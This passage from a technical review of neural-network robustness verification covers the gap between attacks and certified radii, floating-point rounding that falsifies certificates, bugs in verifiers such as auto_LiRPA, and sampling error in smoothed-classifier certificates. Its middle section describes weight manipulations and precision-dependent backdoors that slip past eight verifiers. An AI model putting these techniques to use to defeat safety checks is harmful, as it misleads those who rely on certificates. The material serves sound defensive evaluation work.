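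A step of 0.002 is too coarse to measure the excess of a strong attack. If the critical size is about 0.05, one step is 4% of it, about the same as the excess that Marro and Lombardi measured on MNIST. If robustness is proved only up to 0.003 and the adversarial example is at 0.005, the attack's distance could be anywhere from optimal to 67% too large. Exact distances are better than critical sizes for scoring attacks but worse for comparing networks.

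### The gap between certificate and attack

When d* is unknown, evaluators often compare an attack's distance r with the certified radius R. The true distance lies between them, so the gap has two parts:

r − R = (r − d*) + (d* − R)

The first part is the attack's excess and the second is the looseness of the certificate. Suppose R is 0.50 and r is 0.80, a gap of 0.30. The same gap could mean that the attack is nearly perfect and the certificate is loose, if d* is 0.78, or that the certificate is nearly perfect and the attack is weak, if d* is 0.52.

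Cullen and colleagues report the median percentage by which an attack's distance exceeds the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the Certification Aware Attack's median was 56%. A perfect attack would get this score if the certificates covered 64% of the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, and so would an attack that went 56% too far against perfect certificates. The measure can still rank attacks on the same image, because the certified radius is the same for all of them. It can't show how much a better attack could reduce the distance, and comparing it across defences mixes the strength of the attack with the quality of the certificates.

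Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies an image if its score margin is larger than ε times a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. On a CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 distance of ε = 0.141, 46.1% of test images were certified and attacks succeeded on 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray suspects that the Lipschitz bound is loose, which seems likely, but stronger attacks might also have succeeded on some of these images.

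Comparing two certificates can sometimes show, without an attack, that one of them fails to verify robust images. On a network for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Murray's method proved 79.5% of test images correct and robust within an ℓ2 ball. DeepPoly proved only 49.4% on the same network, using an ℓ∞ box that fits entirely inside that ball. Any image that is robust within the ball is also robust within the box, so at least 30% of the test images are robust within the box but DeepPoly could not prove it. These images went unverified because DeepPoly's certificate was too weak, and no attack within the box could have succeeded on them.

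For smoothed classifiers, nobody can use a tool like MIPVerify to find how much of the gap is due to the attack and how much to the certificate, because the classifier's prediction depends on an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. Researchers can only narrow the gap with stronger attacks and better certificates.

### Rounding and the deployed network

A proof can also be wrong about the network people use, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and ignore the rounding that led to disputed counterexamples in VNN-COMP. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

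*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. The attack uses images that lie almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can change the answer.

The practical effect on normally trained networks seems very small. Murray found false certificates on three of them, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

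Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

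To correct for rounding error, Murray computes a limit on it and subtracts that limit from the margin before certifying. This reduced the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% on the MNIST network and from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's errors against a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. Certifying an image took a few milliseconds.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that verifiers should target the deployed network, including its hardware and software. They gave an MNIST network hidden backdoors that switch on depending on the precision or the order of additions. With one backdoor, the network's accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

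Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and DeepPoly, and every one missed at least two of the backdoors. One of the backdoors that all eight missed never switched on in any environment tested, so it demonstrates a possible failure rather than an observed one. The researchers don't offer a fix, but they suggest that a verifier could be reliable if the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order. Murray's later method covers 32-bit execution under the standard rounding rules, but not systems that depart from them.

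Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong, which makes them less trustworthy than the tools whose rounding problems they might solve.

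Rounding is probably a minor concern in published comparisons of attacks, because the researchers had no reason to sabotage their own networks. PARADE stops shrinking a box as soon as the verifier's lower bound reaches zero, so its proofs may have little slack. But the true margin is usually larger than the bound, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

### Bugs in verifiers

Ordinary programming errors may be a greater danger. In the main track of the 2026 verifier competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, despite the heavy penalty for wrong answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These counts probably miss some false proofs for which no other tool found a counterexample.

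In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test that doesn't depend on other tools. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the permitted region and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any tool that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

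Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported ten with one of their two search strategies, and the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, but neither could run on the transformer networks, which accounted for 19 of the older Marabou's errors.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling (replacing each small patch of an image with its average) correctly only when neighbouring patches did not overlap or leave gaps. In other cases, it gave wrong bounds without any warning. Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers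 suspect the connection to an outside solver.

The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in that version has a counterexample. The original also included ordinary instances, so that developers couldn't assume a proof was always wrong. Without ordinary instances, a team could prevent its tool from reporting any proofs on this benchmark, and a bug that affected other networks would remain hidden.

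How far an evaluator can trust a failed attack depends heavily on how the network was trained. On the networks of Marro and Lombardi, a few standard attacks nearly always came close to the true minimum, but here much longer attacks missed all 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the adversarial regions were tiny.

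A bug in DeepPoly could affect the number of regions that PARADE verifies, but it would probably affect uniform shrinking as well, since both methods use the same verifier. The ranking of the two methods could therefore stay the same even if some of the proofs were false. An evaluator could check the proofs fairly quickly, without a second verifier, by running PGD inside each proved box to look for an image that the network classifies correctly. One such image would refute the proof, unless it was close enough to the boundary for rounding to explain it.

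### False certificates from sampling

Even when the code is perfect, CERTIFY's small chance of error adds up over many certificates. Suppose an evaluator certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at the usual α of 0.001. The expected number of radii that are too large for the true vote is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the errors are independent and each has the full 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one is

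1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Each certificate is at least 99.9% reliable, but the evaluator can't be confident that all 10,000 are correct.

Ten errors in 10,000 change a success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Some of the ten certificates may still be true, because the classifier may be robust well beyond the radius its vote guarantees. The errors matter more if a single false certificate could cause harm, or if a deployed system issues a million certificates a day, since up to 1,000 of those could have too large a radius.

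A stricter α fixes this and only slightly reduces the certified radius. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 certificates hold, the evaluator can divide 0.001 by 10,000 and use α = 10⁻⁷ for each. If 90% of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label at σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.632 to 0.627, less than 1%.

An attack that computes a certificate at every step, as the Certification Aware Attack does, has many chances to succeed by luck on the same image. At α = 0.001, each step at which the wrong class lacks a true majority has up to a 0.1% chance of falsely certifying that class. Over 100 such steps, the chance of at least one false success is up to 9.5%. The remedy, as when picking the best of 500 attacks, is to certify the final image again with fresh noise.
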